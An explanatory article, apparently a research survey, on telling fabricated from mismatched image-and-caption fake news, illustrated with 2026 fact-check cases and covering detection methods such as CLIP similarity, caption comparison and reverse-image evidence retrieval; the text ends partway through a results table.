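# Fabricated and mismatched multimodal fake news: telling the two kinds apart and detecting each

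## What fabricated and mismatched fake news are

Multimodal fake news is false or misleading news that makes its claim by combining two modalities, text and an image, typically in a social-media post with a picture and a caption. There are two main kinds. In a fabricated post, the text and image agree, but someone has altered, generated or invented at least one of them. In a mismatched post, the text misdescribes the image, which is often a genuine photograph.

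Two posts from October 2026 show the contrast. On 17 October, as protests in France over education and the cost of living turned into riots, an account on X posted a picture of an elderly Parisian couple stripped to their underwear near the presidential palace. Other users reshared it without saying that AI had produced it, and an Australian man put it in a video about the riots as though it were a photograph. *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* (Summers, 2026) reports that the file carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that marks an image as AI output, and that the account's user admitted to the BBC where the picture came from. The picture also has visible faults: two heads in the background merge, and two figures on the left share one pair of legs. The Paris prosecutor's office knew of no such attack, though the picture would be fake even if one had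 happened.

A week later, another account on X posted a photograph of the climate activist Greta Thunberg under arrest. According to the text, police in Rome had arrested her for throwing an exploding box of confetti into a fountain in St. Peter's Square. The photograph is real. In Lead Stories' *Greta Thunberg Was NOT Arrested In Rome For Throwing Confetti In Fountain* (2026), the fact-checker Uliana Malashenko describes a reverse image search (a search for earlier copies of a picture) that led to a July 2023 Guardian article about Thunberg's arrest in Malmö, Sweden. The officer's uniform reads "polis", while an Italian one would read "polizia".

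Checking the picture of the elderly couple means finding out whether a camera ever recorded the scene. The Thunberg photograph plainly came from a camera, so the check there is when and where it was taken. A method suited to one kind of fake can miss the other. A watermark check on the Malmö photograph finds nothing, and anyone who treats that result as a pass will let the post through. Comparing the picture of the couple with its caption doesn't help either, because the picture shows exactly what the caption describes. Searching for the source, though, can also help with a generated image. Reporters at France 24 traced the picture of the couple back to the post of 17 October, where it still carried an AI flag.

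Both kinds of fake news can spread about the same event. In *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, Lee and Summers (2026) found a fabricated item, an AI-generated video of migrants hanging flags on the Eiffel Tower, which drew more than six million views on X. They also found a mismatched one, genuine footage of looters in a Nike store that was filmed in Los Angeles in November 2023.

### Where the division comes from

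In February 2025, Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed dividing multimodal fake news into fabricated and mismatched kinds in *Multimodal Inverse Attention Network with Intrinsic Discriminant Feature Exploitation*. They said that detection research had no systematic way of classifying fake news. They define fabricated fake news as text and image that appear consistent but have been deliberately manipulated or synthetically generated in one or more modalities. Their example is a news picture of an animal with the body of a fish and the ears and snout of a pig. In mismatched fake news, the text and image are "semantically or logically inconsistent". Their example pairs a text and a picture from unrelated, real news stories.

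That second definition is too narrow if read strictly. Lead Stories' *Photo Is NOT From World Trade Center On 9/11* (2026) deals with a real photograph from a 2013 fire in Lahore, Pakistan, which circulated as a picture of someone falling from the World Trade Center in 2001. Such a caption can fit what the photograph visibly shows and still conflict with the photograph's history. Since recycled photographs are the classic case of text that misdescribes an image, "mismatched" has to cover false claims about who is in an image, or where or when it was taken, as well as contradictions that a reader can see.

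Zhang and colleagues argue that fabricated posts are harder to detect than mismatched ones, mainly because generative AI is improving so fast. They add that when a detector uses outside knowledge, its performance depends on how current and relevant that knowledge is. The argument is plausible because comparing text and image doesn't expose the fabrication when the two agree. The detector must then look for flaws within the text or the image alone, and better generators produce fewer of them.

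Their own experiment suggests the opposite. They ran four detectors on Fakeddit, a 2019 data set that sorts fake news into several categories, using "manipulated content" as a proxy for fabricated posts and "false connection" as a proxy for mismatched ones. All four detectors reached an accuracy of at least 0.938 on manipulated content, while none exceeded 0.843 on false connection. But Fakeddit predates the image generators of the 2020s, so this result cannot settle a claim about generative AI.

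Aneja, Midoglu and colleagues (2022) argue for the opposite ranking in *ACM Multimedia Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes*, the announcement of a research competition. They call out-of-context media (unaltered images or videos with a false or misleading account of their setting) "much harder to detect than fake media", because nobody has tampered with them. They cite an experiment in which people without search engines judged whether a caption belonged to its image and were right only about 65% of the time.

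Each group of researchers is right about the methods it has in mind, but neither ranking holds for every detection tool. A forensic detector, a program that judges from the image file alone whether someone generated or altered the image, would find nothing wrong with the Lahore photograph, while a program that compares captions with pictures would miss the elderly couple.

### Cheapfakes and deepfakes

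An older and better-known division sorts fakes by the technique used to make them. Paris and Donovan, in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), a report for the research institute Data & Society, coined the term "cheap fake" for audiovisual manipulation done with cheap, accessible software or no software at all. Their examples include Photoshop, lookalikes, speeding footage up or slowing it down, and relabelling footage of one event as another, which they call "re-contextualizing". Their point was that deceiving people with pictures had never required advanced technology.

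"Deepfake" is the earlier word. According to Paris and Donovan, the first widely known face-swap videos that amateurs made with AI appeared in November 2017, and the press soon applied the name to the whole genre. Paris and Donovan reserved it for videos in which machine learning blends or generates human faces and bodies. *Deepfakes and Audiovisual Disinformation* (2019), a paper on the British government's website, already defined it more widely, to include objects and environments. The word now covers any media generated or altered with AI to look authentic, including still pictures. In 2019 Paris and Donovan described deepfakes as the form of manipulation least accessible to the public, but this is no longer true.

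The division by technique cuts across the division into fabricated and mismatched, as the table shows.

| | Fabricated | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheapfake** | A photograph retouched by hand | A genuine photograph with a false caption, such as the Lahore fire |
| **Deepfake** | A generated picture of the event in the caption, such as the elderly couple | A generated picture under a caption that describes something else |

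Lead Stories' *ALTERED Image Shows Shadow Mustache On AfD Leader Alice Weidel* (2026) concerns a 2016 photograph of the German politician to which someone added a shadow on the upper lip, as if a microphone had cast it. The picture is a cheapfake if the forger painted the shadow by hand and a deepfake if the forger used an AI model to add it. Either way, the picture is fabricated, and it can be exposed by finding the original and comparing the two.

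"Cheapfake" is an awkward category for someone building a detector because it includes both retouched photographs, whose pixels hold evidence of the change, and recaptioned ones, in which, as Paris and Donovan put it, "there are no pixels out of order". Aneja and colleagues note that different types of cheapfake call for different tools, and they confine their competition to recaptioned photographs. Knowing the technique behind a fake helps little in deciding where to look first, but it still matters once a post is known to be fabricated, because a paintbrush tool and an image generator may leave different traces.

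### How a program compares text with an image

To compare a text with an image, a program must first convert both to numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to a text or an image, ideally so that items with similar content receive similar vectors. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but a toy model that uses two might give the caption "police lead a protester away" the vector (0.8, 0.6), a photograph of an arrest (0.6, 0.8) and a photograph of an empty beach (0.6, −0.8).

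Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. All three toy vectors have length 1, so the division changes nothing. The caption and the arrest score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, while the caption and the beach score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a low score suggests that a picture has little to do with its caption. A high score shows only that the two are about similar things, so a caption about Thunberg's arrest in Rome may well score high against a photograph of her arrest in Malmö.

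One cosine for a whole post is also coarse, since a caption can fit most of a picture and contradict one corner of it. Attention allows a finer comparison. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, represent a text as up to 196 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an image as a grid of 14 by 14 patches, with a vector for each token and each patch. Their network derives a "query" vector from every token, and a "key" and a "value" vector from every patch. It then works out, for each token, how much weight each patch should get:

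weights = softmax(query · key / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and softmax turns a set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose d is 4 and the token "flag" has a product of 4 with the key of one patch and 0 with the key of another. Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the patches' values were the single numbers 10 and 20, the network would pass on 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 20, or about 11.2, which is close to the matching patch's value of 10.

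This kind of attention gives more weight to whatever matches, even though the tool is meant to find contradictions. Zhang and colleagues worry that this leads a network to learn false consistencies, and their network adds a second set of weights that favours what does not match.

### How to read a detector's scores

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 posts, of which 100 are fake. It flags 120 posts, 80 of which are fake. The usual measures are as follows.

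| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 80 / 120 = 0.67 |
| Recall, or true positive rate | Share of fakes that the detector flags | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | Share of genuine posts that it wrongly flags | 40 / 900 = 0.044 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.73 |

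A detector gets a high F1 only if its precision and recall are both high. A program that raised only 10 flags, all correct, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18. Plain accuracy, the share of all posts labeled correctly, is easier to inflate. The detector in the example has an accuracy of 0.94, but a program that never flagged anything would still score 0.90.

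Most detectors score each post and flag those that exceed a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine posts. A true positive rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

Precision also depends on what share of the posts are fake. On Weibo17, a set of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, the network of Zhang and colleagues reached a precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.920, which gives an F1 of 0.935. It recognised 95.2% of the genuine posts, so its false positive rate was 0.048. These figures are consistent only if the test set held about as many fake posts as genuine ones. If the same network, with the same recall and false positive rate, were run on 10,000 posts of which 100 were fake, it would catch 92 fakes and wrongly flag about 475 genuine posts. Its precision would drop to 0.16, meaning that about five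 in six flags would be false alarms.

### The question to test

Separate tests for fabricated and mismatched posts can each examine the evidence relevant to that kind, but combining them can increase false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of genuine posts, their errors are independent, and a flag from either is enough to label a post fake, together they wrongly flag nearly 10%. A single program trained on all the posts avoids adding together the false alarms of two tests, but its overall score can hide poor performance on one kind. The recall of 0.80 in the example above could come from finding 48 of 50 fabricated posts but only 32 of 50 mismatched ones.

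Sorting posts into the two kinds is also difficult in practice, because they are not labeled and some could count as both. The text of the Thunberg post, for example, came from a self-described satire network and quotes an Interpol director who does not exist, so the post combines an invented story with a recycled photograph.

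## Deciding which kind a post is

Anyone building a detector or its training data needs a rule for sorting posts into the two kinds. Four questions, asked in order, are enough to classify most posts.

1. Did someone generate the image, or alter it in a way that changes what it shows? If so, and if the text agrees with the image, the post is fabricated.
2. Does the text contradict something that a reader can see in the image? If so, the post has a visible mismatch.
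3. Does the text misstate when or where a camera recorded the image, who is in it, or what event it shows? If so, the post has a mismatch of origin.
4. Is the text false whatever the image shows? If so, and if the other answers are all no, the post is fabricated, and the invented part is the text.

The remaining questions still matter after one is answered yes, because one post can be false in several ways. An answer can also be "unknown". A missing watermark doesn't prove that a camera took the picture, and a reverse image search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the caption is right.

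The order matters most for recaptioned photographs. The text of the Thunberg post misdescribes the photograph, and its claim is also false, since police in Rome had not arrested her. Someone who first asked whether the text was true would classify the post as invented text and might never look for the Malmö original. *MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector called MMD-Agent that checks the text first, then the image, and then compares the two. That order suits the paper's categories, which count a rumour with a supporting picture as false text, whether the picture is generated or real.

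Sorting posts also requires deciding what counts as text. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fake News Detection by Using an Entity-enhanced Framework*, estimated that in more than 20% of the multimodal fake news in a Weibo data set, the words inside the picture contained the whole false story, while the text of the post was often just a comment on it. Words laid over a picture should therefore be treated as text, while words that seem to be part of the scene should be treated as part of the image. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) give an example of the latter in *AMMeBa*, a survey of the images in fact-checked claims, where someone had replaced the name "Singapore Airlines" on an aircraft.

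Not every edit counts as an alteration. Dufour and colleagues require that the change bear on the false claim, and Liu and colleagues left purely aesthetic edits out of their data because these don't make a picture less factual. Even a change in brightness, which is usually harmless, can count. Dufour and colleagues include among their historical manipulations a 1994 Time magazine cover that darkened O. J. Simpson's police photograph, making him look more sinister.

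### The four combinations

Whether the image is altered and whether the text fits it are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | Text fits the image | Text does not fit the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Image altered or generated** | Fabricated | Mismatched, with a fake image as well |
| **Image unaltered** | Genuine, or fabricated if the text is false on its own | Mismatched |

A post with a fake image and a text that doesn't fit it needs both labels, because a forensic detector and a comparison of text with image could each catch it. A post with an unaltered image and a fitting text is harder to classify, because it could be honest news or an invented story illustrated with a suitable photograph. Neither examining the pixels nor comparing the text with the image can separate the two.

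### Four posts, sorted

From August 2026, Facebook users shared a video of the Nigerian politician Ned Nwoko campaigning for the presidential candidate Atiku Abubakar while the audience chanted the name of another politician, Peter Obi. It looked like current news because an election was due in January 2027. allAfrica's *Old Video of Nigerian Politician Ned Nwoko Campaigning* (2026), a fact-check by Africa Check, dates the footage to a few days before the 2023 general election. The footage is real and shows Nwoko doing what the text describes, so only the implied date is false. The post is mismatched because the answer is yes only to the question about origin. An old photograph presented as new would be classified the same way.

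A picture that circulated in autumn 2026 shows Clint Eastwood, Sean Connery, Robert Redford, Sophia Loren and Claudia Cardinale at a meal overlooking the sea in Malibu, supposedly in 1965. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Clint Eastwood, Sophia Loren And Other Celebrities* (2026) traces it to a Facebook account that specialises in AI-generated scenes of celebrities from years ago. The caption fits the picture, but the picture is generated, so the post is fabricated. The question about origin doesn't apply because no camera recorded the scene, so it has no true date or place that the caption could misstate.

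AI "enhancement" is harder to classify because it starts from a real image. In January 2026, federal immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, and a picture that appeared to show the moment of the shooting spread widely. According to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026), someone had used AI to sharpen a still from a genuine video, which is blurry at that point. In the sharpened picture, an officer has no head or hands, and the sole of a boot looks like a lump of rock. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, explains that the flaws look like crisp detail in places where the original was indistinct.

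The caption is true, since the shooting happened, and the source is correct. The post is still fabricated, because the details a viewer would study did not come from the camera. Those details mattered because federal and local authorities disagreed about whether Pretti had been brandishing a gun. In *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, Briceño (2026) examined an AI-altered picture of the same scene in which Pretti seems to hold a handgun, although videos show him holding a phone. A retired general posted the picture on X without a caption, in reply to officials' statements about the shooting. A program given only that post would have had no text to compare with the picture, although anyone who read the thread could see what the picture was meant to prove.

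People who share such material sometimes disclose the use of AI, but not always accurately. *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* (Duke, 2026) describes a clip with a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks that its poster had called "AI enhanced". Duke argues that this phrase suggests only less blur and better quality, and that "AI-generated" was the right label because the tool had added to the scene. The choice of label doesn't affect which kind of post this is, because the tool changed what the images show in either case.

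The last of the four posts appeared after Eid al-Fitr in 2026, when an X user shared a picture of Muslims blocking traffic by praying on a road and wrote, "This is Abuja highway". Dubawa's *Photo of Muslims worshipping on Abuja road, AI-generated* (2026) points out that the traffic in the picture keeps to the left, while Nigerians drive on the right. On the other side of the road, some people sit or kneel with books that look like Bibles. Two AI-image detectors, Sightengine and ZeroGPT, each scored the picture 98%.

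The image is generated, and the text also contradicts it, at least for a viewer who knows which side of the road Nigerians drive on. Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *MIC*, their work on generated images that broadly depict the claimed event but get a detail wrong for the place, culture or period. They list nine types of detail, including clothing, flags, architecture, road signs and vegetation. If the post can have only one label, "fabricated" is the better choice, because the picture fits the caption's main claim that worshippers are blocking a road. The wrong side of the road is a generation error worth recording as evidence. A generated picture of a flood under a caption about a fire would be mismatched, because the picture contradicts the main claim.

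Dubawa concludes that the claim about worshippers on the Abuja highway is false because the picture is AI-generated. But exposing the picture only removes the evidence for the claim. It doesn't show that nobody prayed on a road in Abuja. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) is more careful about the Paris picture, which it describes as an AI image of an "unconfirmed incident". Until someone checks the event itself, we don't know whether the text is false regardless of the image.

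### Mismatches that nobody can see

The four questions treat visible mismatches and mismatches of origin separately because detecting them requires different evidence. A reader can find a visible mismatch by looking at the post, sometimes with the help of general knowledge, but has to find out where the image came from to detect a mismatch of origin.

Early work on detection tended to assume that mismatched posts were typical. Qi and colleagues observed that people often make fake news by reposting outdated images. They argued that it is difficult to find an unaltered image that suits an untrue story, so they expected the text and image to be inconsistent. In their example, the text is about a man called Dallas Jones, but the photograph shows the arrest of the actor Cuba Gooding Jr. A program that recognises the actor's face can catch this mismatch.

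It would not catch the Nwoko video, in which the face is the right one. Nor would it catch a photograph described in *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023), which shows the grounds of a music festival covered in rubbish. The caption says it was taken in June 2022, after Greta Thunberg spoke there, but it dates from 2015. Rubbish in a field looks much the same in either year, so the caption fits the picture. The post therefore belongs at first with honest news, as an unaltered image whose text fits, and counts as mismatched only once someone has found the earlier photograph.

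Zhang and colleagues' definition depends on whether text and image appear consistent, and it gives a different result. The festival post appears consistent, and somebody made up its caption, so on a strict reading it is fabricated text. It would still be fabricated text after someone found the 2015 original.

Labeling posts by appearance has some merit here, because the network uses no outside knowledge and can judge only what the post contains. Labeling them by their true history instead would mark the festival post as mismatched even though its caption and picture match. A program trained on such labels may learn the wrong rule or rely on some accidental feature of the data.

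But a definition by appearance puts the festival photograph in the same class as the Malibu barbecue, although only the barbecue has anything for a forensic detector to find. It also makes the label depend on the viewer. The text and image of the Abuja post seem consistent unless the viewer knows which side of the road Nigerians drive on.

Sorting posts by the image's actual history is therefore more useful for choosing a check, although the label may change as evidence comes in. It helps to give unaltered-looking images with fitting text and no known source their own label, such as "origin unknown", instead of counting them as genuine. It also helps to record separately whether a mismatch is visible, so that nobody faults a program that checks only the post for missing a mismatch that can't be detected from it.

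### Translating between category schemes

Researchers have divided false posts in several other ways, often using the same words for different things. Four of these schemes come up repeatedly in work on detection.

*r/Fakeddit* (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019) uses six labels: true, satire or parody, misleading content, imposter content, false connection and manipulated content. "Manipulated content" covers doctored images, and "false connection" covers images that don't accurately support their text. Each post takes its label from the Reddit forum where it appeared. The five labels for fake posts come from misinformation researcher Claire Wardle's list of seven types. Nakamura and colleagues dropped the other two types because they found no matching forums.

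The two missing types are "fabricated content" and "false context", Wardle's name for genuine material shared with a false account of its setting. Fakeddit therefore has no label for mismatches of origin. Zhang and colleagues used "false connection" to stand for mismatched posts, so they mainly tested visible mismatches. The labels are also hard to apply. When two of the researchers labeled 150 posts by hand, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nakamura and colleagues took this as a sign that some posts fit more than one label.

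Papadopoulos and colleagues recognise two kinds of false pair, both mismatched. In an "out-of-context" pair, the caption is true of something other than the image. In a "miscaptioned" pair, the caption contains a falsehood about the image. Their use of "out-of-context" is narrower than usual. The Thunberg photograph is out of context in the ordinary sense, but in their scheme it is miscaptioned because no arrest in Rome took place. They deliberately leave out most fabricated posts, since a program could judge many of these from either the text or the image alone.

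They make an exception for manipulated or generated images that were not made to deceive, if a later caption misrepresents where the images came from. The Malibu picture might well qualify, if the account that made it meant it as harmless nostalgia. They would then label a plainly fabricated post as miscaptioned.

Liu and colleagues classify posts by where the falsehood is. "Textual veracity distortion" is a false text with a supporting image. "Visual veracity distortion" is a true text with an image that conflicts with the facts, such as a caption about boats on the Thames with a generated picture of the Queen's face in the river. In "cross-modal consistency distortion", the text and image start out true but don't belong together because someone has swapped or edited one of them. The scheme is clear about where the error is, but it splits recaptioned photographs into two groups. A true caption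 on the wrong photograph is a consistency distortion, while a false rumour with a closely related real photograph is a textual one.

Dufour and colleagues classify the ways people make an image support a false claim. "Content manipulation" means altering or generating the image. "Context manipulation" means giving false details about it, with subcategories for date or time, location, identity, circumstance and unusual cases. They add "text-based images", in which words on the image make the false claim and the rest of the picture is irrelevant, and a class for fake official documents. An altered photograph with a false date can be labelled as both content and context manipulation. Allowing such overlap makes this scheme the easiest of the four to match with the sorting questions.

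| Kind of post | Fakeddit | VERITE | MMFakeBench | AMMeBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, with an altered or generated image | Manipulated content | Mostly left out | Visual distortion if the text is true; textual if a false text comes with a generated image | Content manipulation |
| Fabricated text with a real photograph as mere illustration | Misleading content, at best | Left out | Textual distortion | Not an image-based claim |
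| Visible mismatch | False connection | Out-of-context or miscaptioned | Usually consistency distortion | Context manipulation |
| Mismatch of origin | No label | Out-of-context or miscaptioned | Consistency distortion if the text is true of another image; textual if it is false | Context manipulation |

The translations are approximate. The festival photograph would be "miscaptioned" in VERITE, "textual veracity distortion" in MMFakeBench, and a manipulation of date and circumstance in AMMeBa. A detector that does well on "textual distortion" may therefore have learned to recognise rumours, recaptioned photographs or both, and the category score alone doesn't show which.

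### Satire, illustrations and generated images of true events

Some posts contain something untrue or artificial without being fake news, and the sorting questions would misfile them if a sorter applied them mechanically.

Nakamura and colleagues count satire as fake, while Papadopoulos and colleagues exclude articles that fact-checkers rated as satire. Excluding it is the better policy for a news detector, because readers who recognise a joke are not deceived by it. But when someone passes the joke on as news, the new post should go through the four questions like any other. The same text and image can therefore be satire on one account and fake on another, and a program needs information about the account to tell them apart.

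An illustration may have nothing to do with whether the post is true. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the example of a claim about dead people turning up to vote, paired with an only loosely related picture. To test for this, Dufour and colleagues count an image as relevant if removing it would make the claim incoherent, unsupported or much less effective, or would eliminate the claim altogether. If removing the picture has none of these effects, the sorter should treat the post as a claim in text. The test requires some judgment, and Dufour and colleagues needed several rounds of trial labeling before they agreed on how to apply it.

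Researchers disagree more about generated images that depict something true. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of images labeled "supported" or "refuted" according to whether the depicted situation has a basis in fact, however the image was made. By this standard, a faithful generated picture of a real event is not false, and some of the supported images are AI-generated pictures of documented situations.

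Whether a news post with a made-up picture is fabricated depends on how the post presents the picture. If the post openly presents it as an illustration, all that matters is whether the event happened. If the post presents it as a photograph, the post is fabricated even if the event happened, because it offers evidence that doesn't exist.

Which kind a post is can also depend on which details are considered, as a dispute in Nigeria in November 2026 illustrates. Dada Olusegun, a media aide to President Bola Tinubu, posted a picture of a huge crowd with the caption "Plateau State for PBAT", an abbreviation for the president. allAfrica's *Tinubu's Aide Allegedly Shares Ai-Generated Image of Plateau Campaign Rally* (2026) reports that other users accused him of sharing an AI-generated image, and that some posted footage of empty seats at the venue. The rally did take place, but if the accusation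 is right, the post is still fabricated, because the picture was meant to show the size of the crowd.

A data set can accommodate both views if it has one field for how the image was made and another for whether the situation it shows is real. People building detectors can then use the first field to catch fake photographs and the second to catch false news.

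## Testing whether the text fits the image

The simplest test of a caption uses only the post itself. More demanding tests identify the people in the picture, compare several captions of the same image, or search the web for the image's history. Simple tests can find many visible mismatches, but detecting a caption that misstates the image's origin usually requires a search.

### Embedding similarity

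The simplest program computes the cosine similarity between the caption's vector t and the image's vector v, and flags the post if the score falls below a threshold:

cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (‖t‖ × ‖v‖)

This works when the caption has the wrong subject, but a wrong date barely affects the result. For example, a 2015 photograph of festival rubbish circulated with the date June 2022. In the invented numbers below, each vector has three entries, and only the last one changes with the year.

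| Item | Illustrative vector | Cosine with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph | (8, 6, 1) | |
| "Rubbish left after a music festival, June 2015" | (6, 8, 1) | 0.960 |
| "Rubbish left after a music festival, June 2022" | (6, 8, 2) | 0.956 |
| "Councillors vote on the budget, June 2015" | (−6, 8, 1) | 0.010 |

A caption with the wrong subject loses almost its whole score, but a wrong year lowers the score by just 0.004. Scores for genuine captions vary by much more than this, so no threshold can detect a wrong year.

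Real scores follow the same pattern. In *Similarity over Factuality* (2024), Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues used CLIP to score the image-caption pairs in VERITE. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The median cosine similarity was 0.31 for genuine pairs and 0.24 for pairs whose caption belonged to a different image. "Miscaptioned" pairs, such as the festival post, had a median of 0.29, almost the same as genuine pairs.

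More elaborate comparisons within the post have the same limitation. *Image-Text Out-Of-Context Detection Using Synthetic Multimodal Misinformation* (Shalabi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to write a new caption for the image and another to generate a new image from the original caption. A detector can then compare the two captions and the two images without searching the web. This may make a wrong subject easier to spot, but neither the generated caption nor the generated image contains information about when the original photo was taken.

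### Convincing mismatches made by machine

Researchers need thousands of mismatched posts to train and test a detector, and fact-checkers don't identify enough. Early data sets paired captions with random images, which made the task too easy. Given a news caption and five photographs, CLIP picked the right photograph 97.4% of the time without special training.

Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, set out to make mismatches that could fool people. They started with genuine photographs and captions from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. For each caption, they had a program find a photograph from another story, using one of four methods:

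- the photograph whose CLIP vector was most similar to the caption's
- the photograph whose own caption was most similar to the given one
- a photograph of a person named in the caption, but in a different setting
- a photograph of the same type of scene at a different event.

A caption about Japan's earthquake and tsunami, for example, could be paired with a photo of a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile. A caption about Angela Merkel was paired with a photo of a different politician, Ingeborg Berggreen-Merkel. The caption and photo had to come from stories at least 30 days apart, to avoid pairs that matched by accident.

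Luo and colleagues then used CLIP to filter the results until the false photograph scored at least as high as the true one in half the cases. They also used every caption twice, once with its own photograph and once with a false one, so that a program reading only the text would do no better than chance.

They showed 200 of these pairs to crowd workers, with five workers judging each pair, and told them not to use search engines. Overall, the workers were right 65.6% of the time, the figure that the organisers of the cheapfakes competition cited. But the workers were strongly biased towards believing that a picture belonged with its caption. They recognised 96.2% of the genuine pairs and only 35.0% of the mismatched ones. When workers thought a search engine would help, they were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 76.0% when they didn't.

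Programs did no better at first. CLIP, after further training on the task, reached an accuracy of 60.2% on an even mixture of the four kinds of mismatch, and 66.1% when Luo and colleagues trained it on all their data. By 2024, Papadopoulos and colleagues had reached 80.7% with a small classifier whose only input was the cosine similarity between image and caption. They used a larger version of CLIP than the one used in the filter, which may be why it could still detect a difference despite the filtering.

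### Checking the names

Checking the names in a caption is a more specific test than measuring overall similarity. A program can extract the people, places and organisations named and try to recognise them in the picture, or it can search for reference pictures of each one and measure how closely they resemble the image.

General vision-language models used to be weak at testing whether a text fits its image. Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *SNIFFER*, found that the model InstructBLIP tended to answer "man" or "woman" where a news caption would give a name. They built their detector, SNIFFER, by training InstructBLIP further in two stages. They first trained it to write captions for about 368,000 news photographs, which taught it to connect faces and places with names. They then trained it on mismatched pairs from NewsCLIPpings, with explanations of what was wrong, and an equal number of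 genuine pairs.

GPT-4 wrote 35,536 of those explanations from text alone. It compared the false caption with the photograph's true caption, picked out the most likely contradiction (a different person, for example) and described it as if it had been given the photograph. When SNIFFER examines a new post, Google's image-recognition service also supplies names for what appears in the image.

A program can reach the right verdict but explain it wrongly. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a photograph of Harry Thomas Jr. appears under a caption about other people. InstructBLIP and GPT-4V both detected that he didn't fit the caption but misidentified him as someone else mentioned in it, so a fact-checker who repeated their explanation would publish a new error.

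It is also unclear how many of the names should match, because news captions often mention people who aren't in the picture. In one false pair from NewsCLIPpings, the caption puts Mitt Romney and Rand Paul at a rally, but only Romney is visible. A program that requires everyone named to be visible would catch this pair but also flag many genuine stories. A program that requires only one match would miss the pair, along with the video of Ned Nwoko, which does show him but at a different election from the one claimed.

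Events are harder still to check because, as Qi and colleagues point out, close-ups of public figures giving speeches look much the same whatever the occasion. In the human experiment on NewsCLIPpings, crowd workers had the most difficulty with pairs that reused a photograph of the right person.

### Comparing two captions of one image

If the same photograph has circulated with two captions, a program can look for a conflict between them. *COSMOS* (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021) checks whether both captions refer to the same part of the picture and whether they mean different things.

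Their program first draws boxes around up to ten objects in the image. It gives each box a vector bᵢ and each caption a vector c, and scores the match between image and caption by the best box:

S = maxᵢ (bᵢ · c)

It learned these vectors from 160,000 news images by scoring each image's own caption higher than a random caption from another image. This training needed no captions labeled as false.

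To test a photograph with two captions, the program finds the box in the image that best matches each caption. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and if the result exceeds 0.5, it treats the boxes as showing the same object. A separate language model scores how similar the captions are in meaning. The program flags the image as out of context if the boxes show the same object and the similarity score is below 0.5.

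The boxes matter because two very different captions can both be true of the same image: one might describe a politician in the foreground and the other a burning car behind her. On 1,700 test images, half of them out of context, the full method was right 85% of the time, versus 77% for a language model that compared only the captions.

The rule suits captions that give different accounts of the same person or object, but it is less suited to captions that differ in only one detail. For example, the similarity between "Police arrest Greta Thunberg in Malmö" and "Police arrest Greta Thunberg in Rome" would probably exceed 0.5, so the program would pass them.

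Finding a conflict between two captions doesn't show which one is false, and both may be. The later competition on cheapfakes therefore had a separate task in which the program was given only one caption and had to decide whether it was genuine. Aneja and colleagues considered this difficult even for human moderators, unless they already knew where the image came from. They still thought finding conflicts was useful, because it tells fact-checkers which images to look into first. But most posts have only one caption, so someone has to find another to compare it with.

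### Searching for evidence

*Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking* (Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, 2021) describes a program that automates that search in both directions. The program runs a reverse image search, collects the captions and page titles that accompany other copies of the picture, and compares them with the caption in the post. It also searches for images using the caption, collects up to ten and compares them with the picture.

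Many of the retrieved results are irrelevant, so the network uses attention to give more weight to those that best match the post. It then combines the two comparisons with CLIP's direct comparison of picture and caption. On NewsCLIPpings, the combination reached 84.7%, compared with 66.1% for CLIP alone.

The same evidence also helped people. Eight crowd workers who saw the search results for 100 pairs averaged 81.0% accuracy, and the network scored 80% on the same pairs. Workers without evidence had reached only 65.6%, although that experiment used different pairs.

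SNIFFER also runs a reverse image search, but uses a language model to judge whether the retrieved text supports the caption. The model then weighs this result against the check of names and picture, and writes a verdict with an explanation. SNIFFER reached 88.4% on NewsCLIPpings. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a user study that built a chatbot around SNIFFER's design, InstructBLIP without SNIFFER's extra training scored 47.4%, slightly worse than guessing.

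Papadopoulos and colleagues used a much simpler method, MUSE, to test whether these results show steady progress towards programs that reason about evidence, as they seem to. MUSE takes four items: the image, the caption, the most similar retrieved image and the most similar retrieved text. It computes the cosine similarity of each of the six possible pairs and passes the six numbers to an ordinary classifier.

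| Method on NewsCLIPpings | Searches the web | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with further training (2021) | No | 66.1% |
| Cosine of image and caption (2024) | No | 80.7% |
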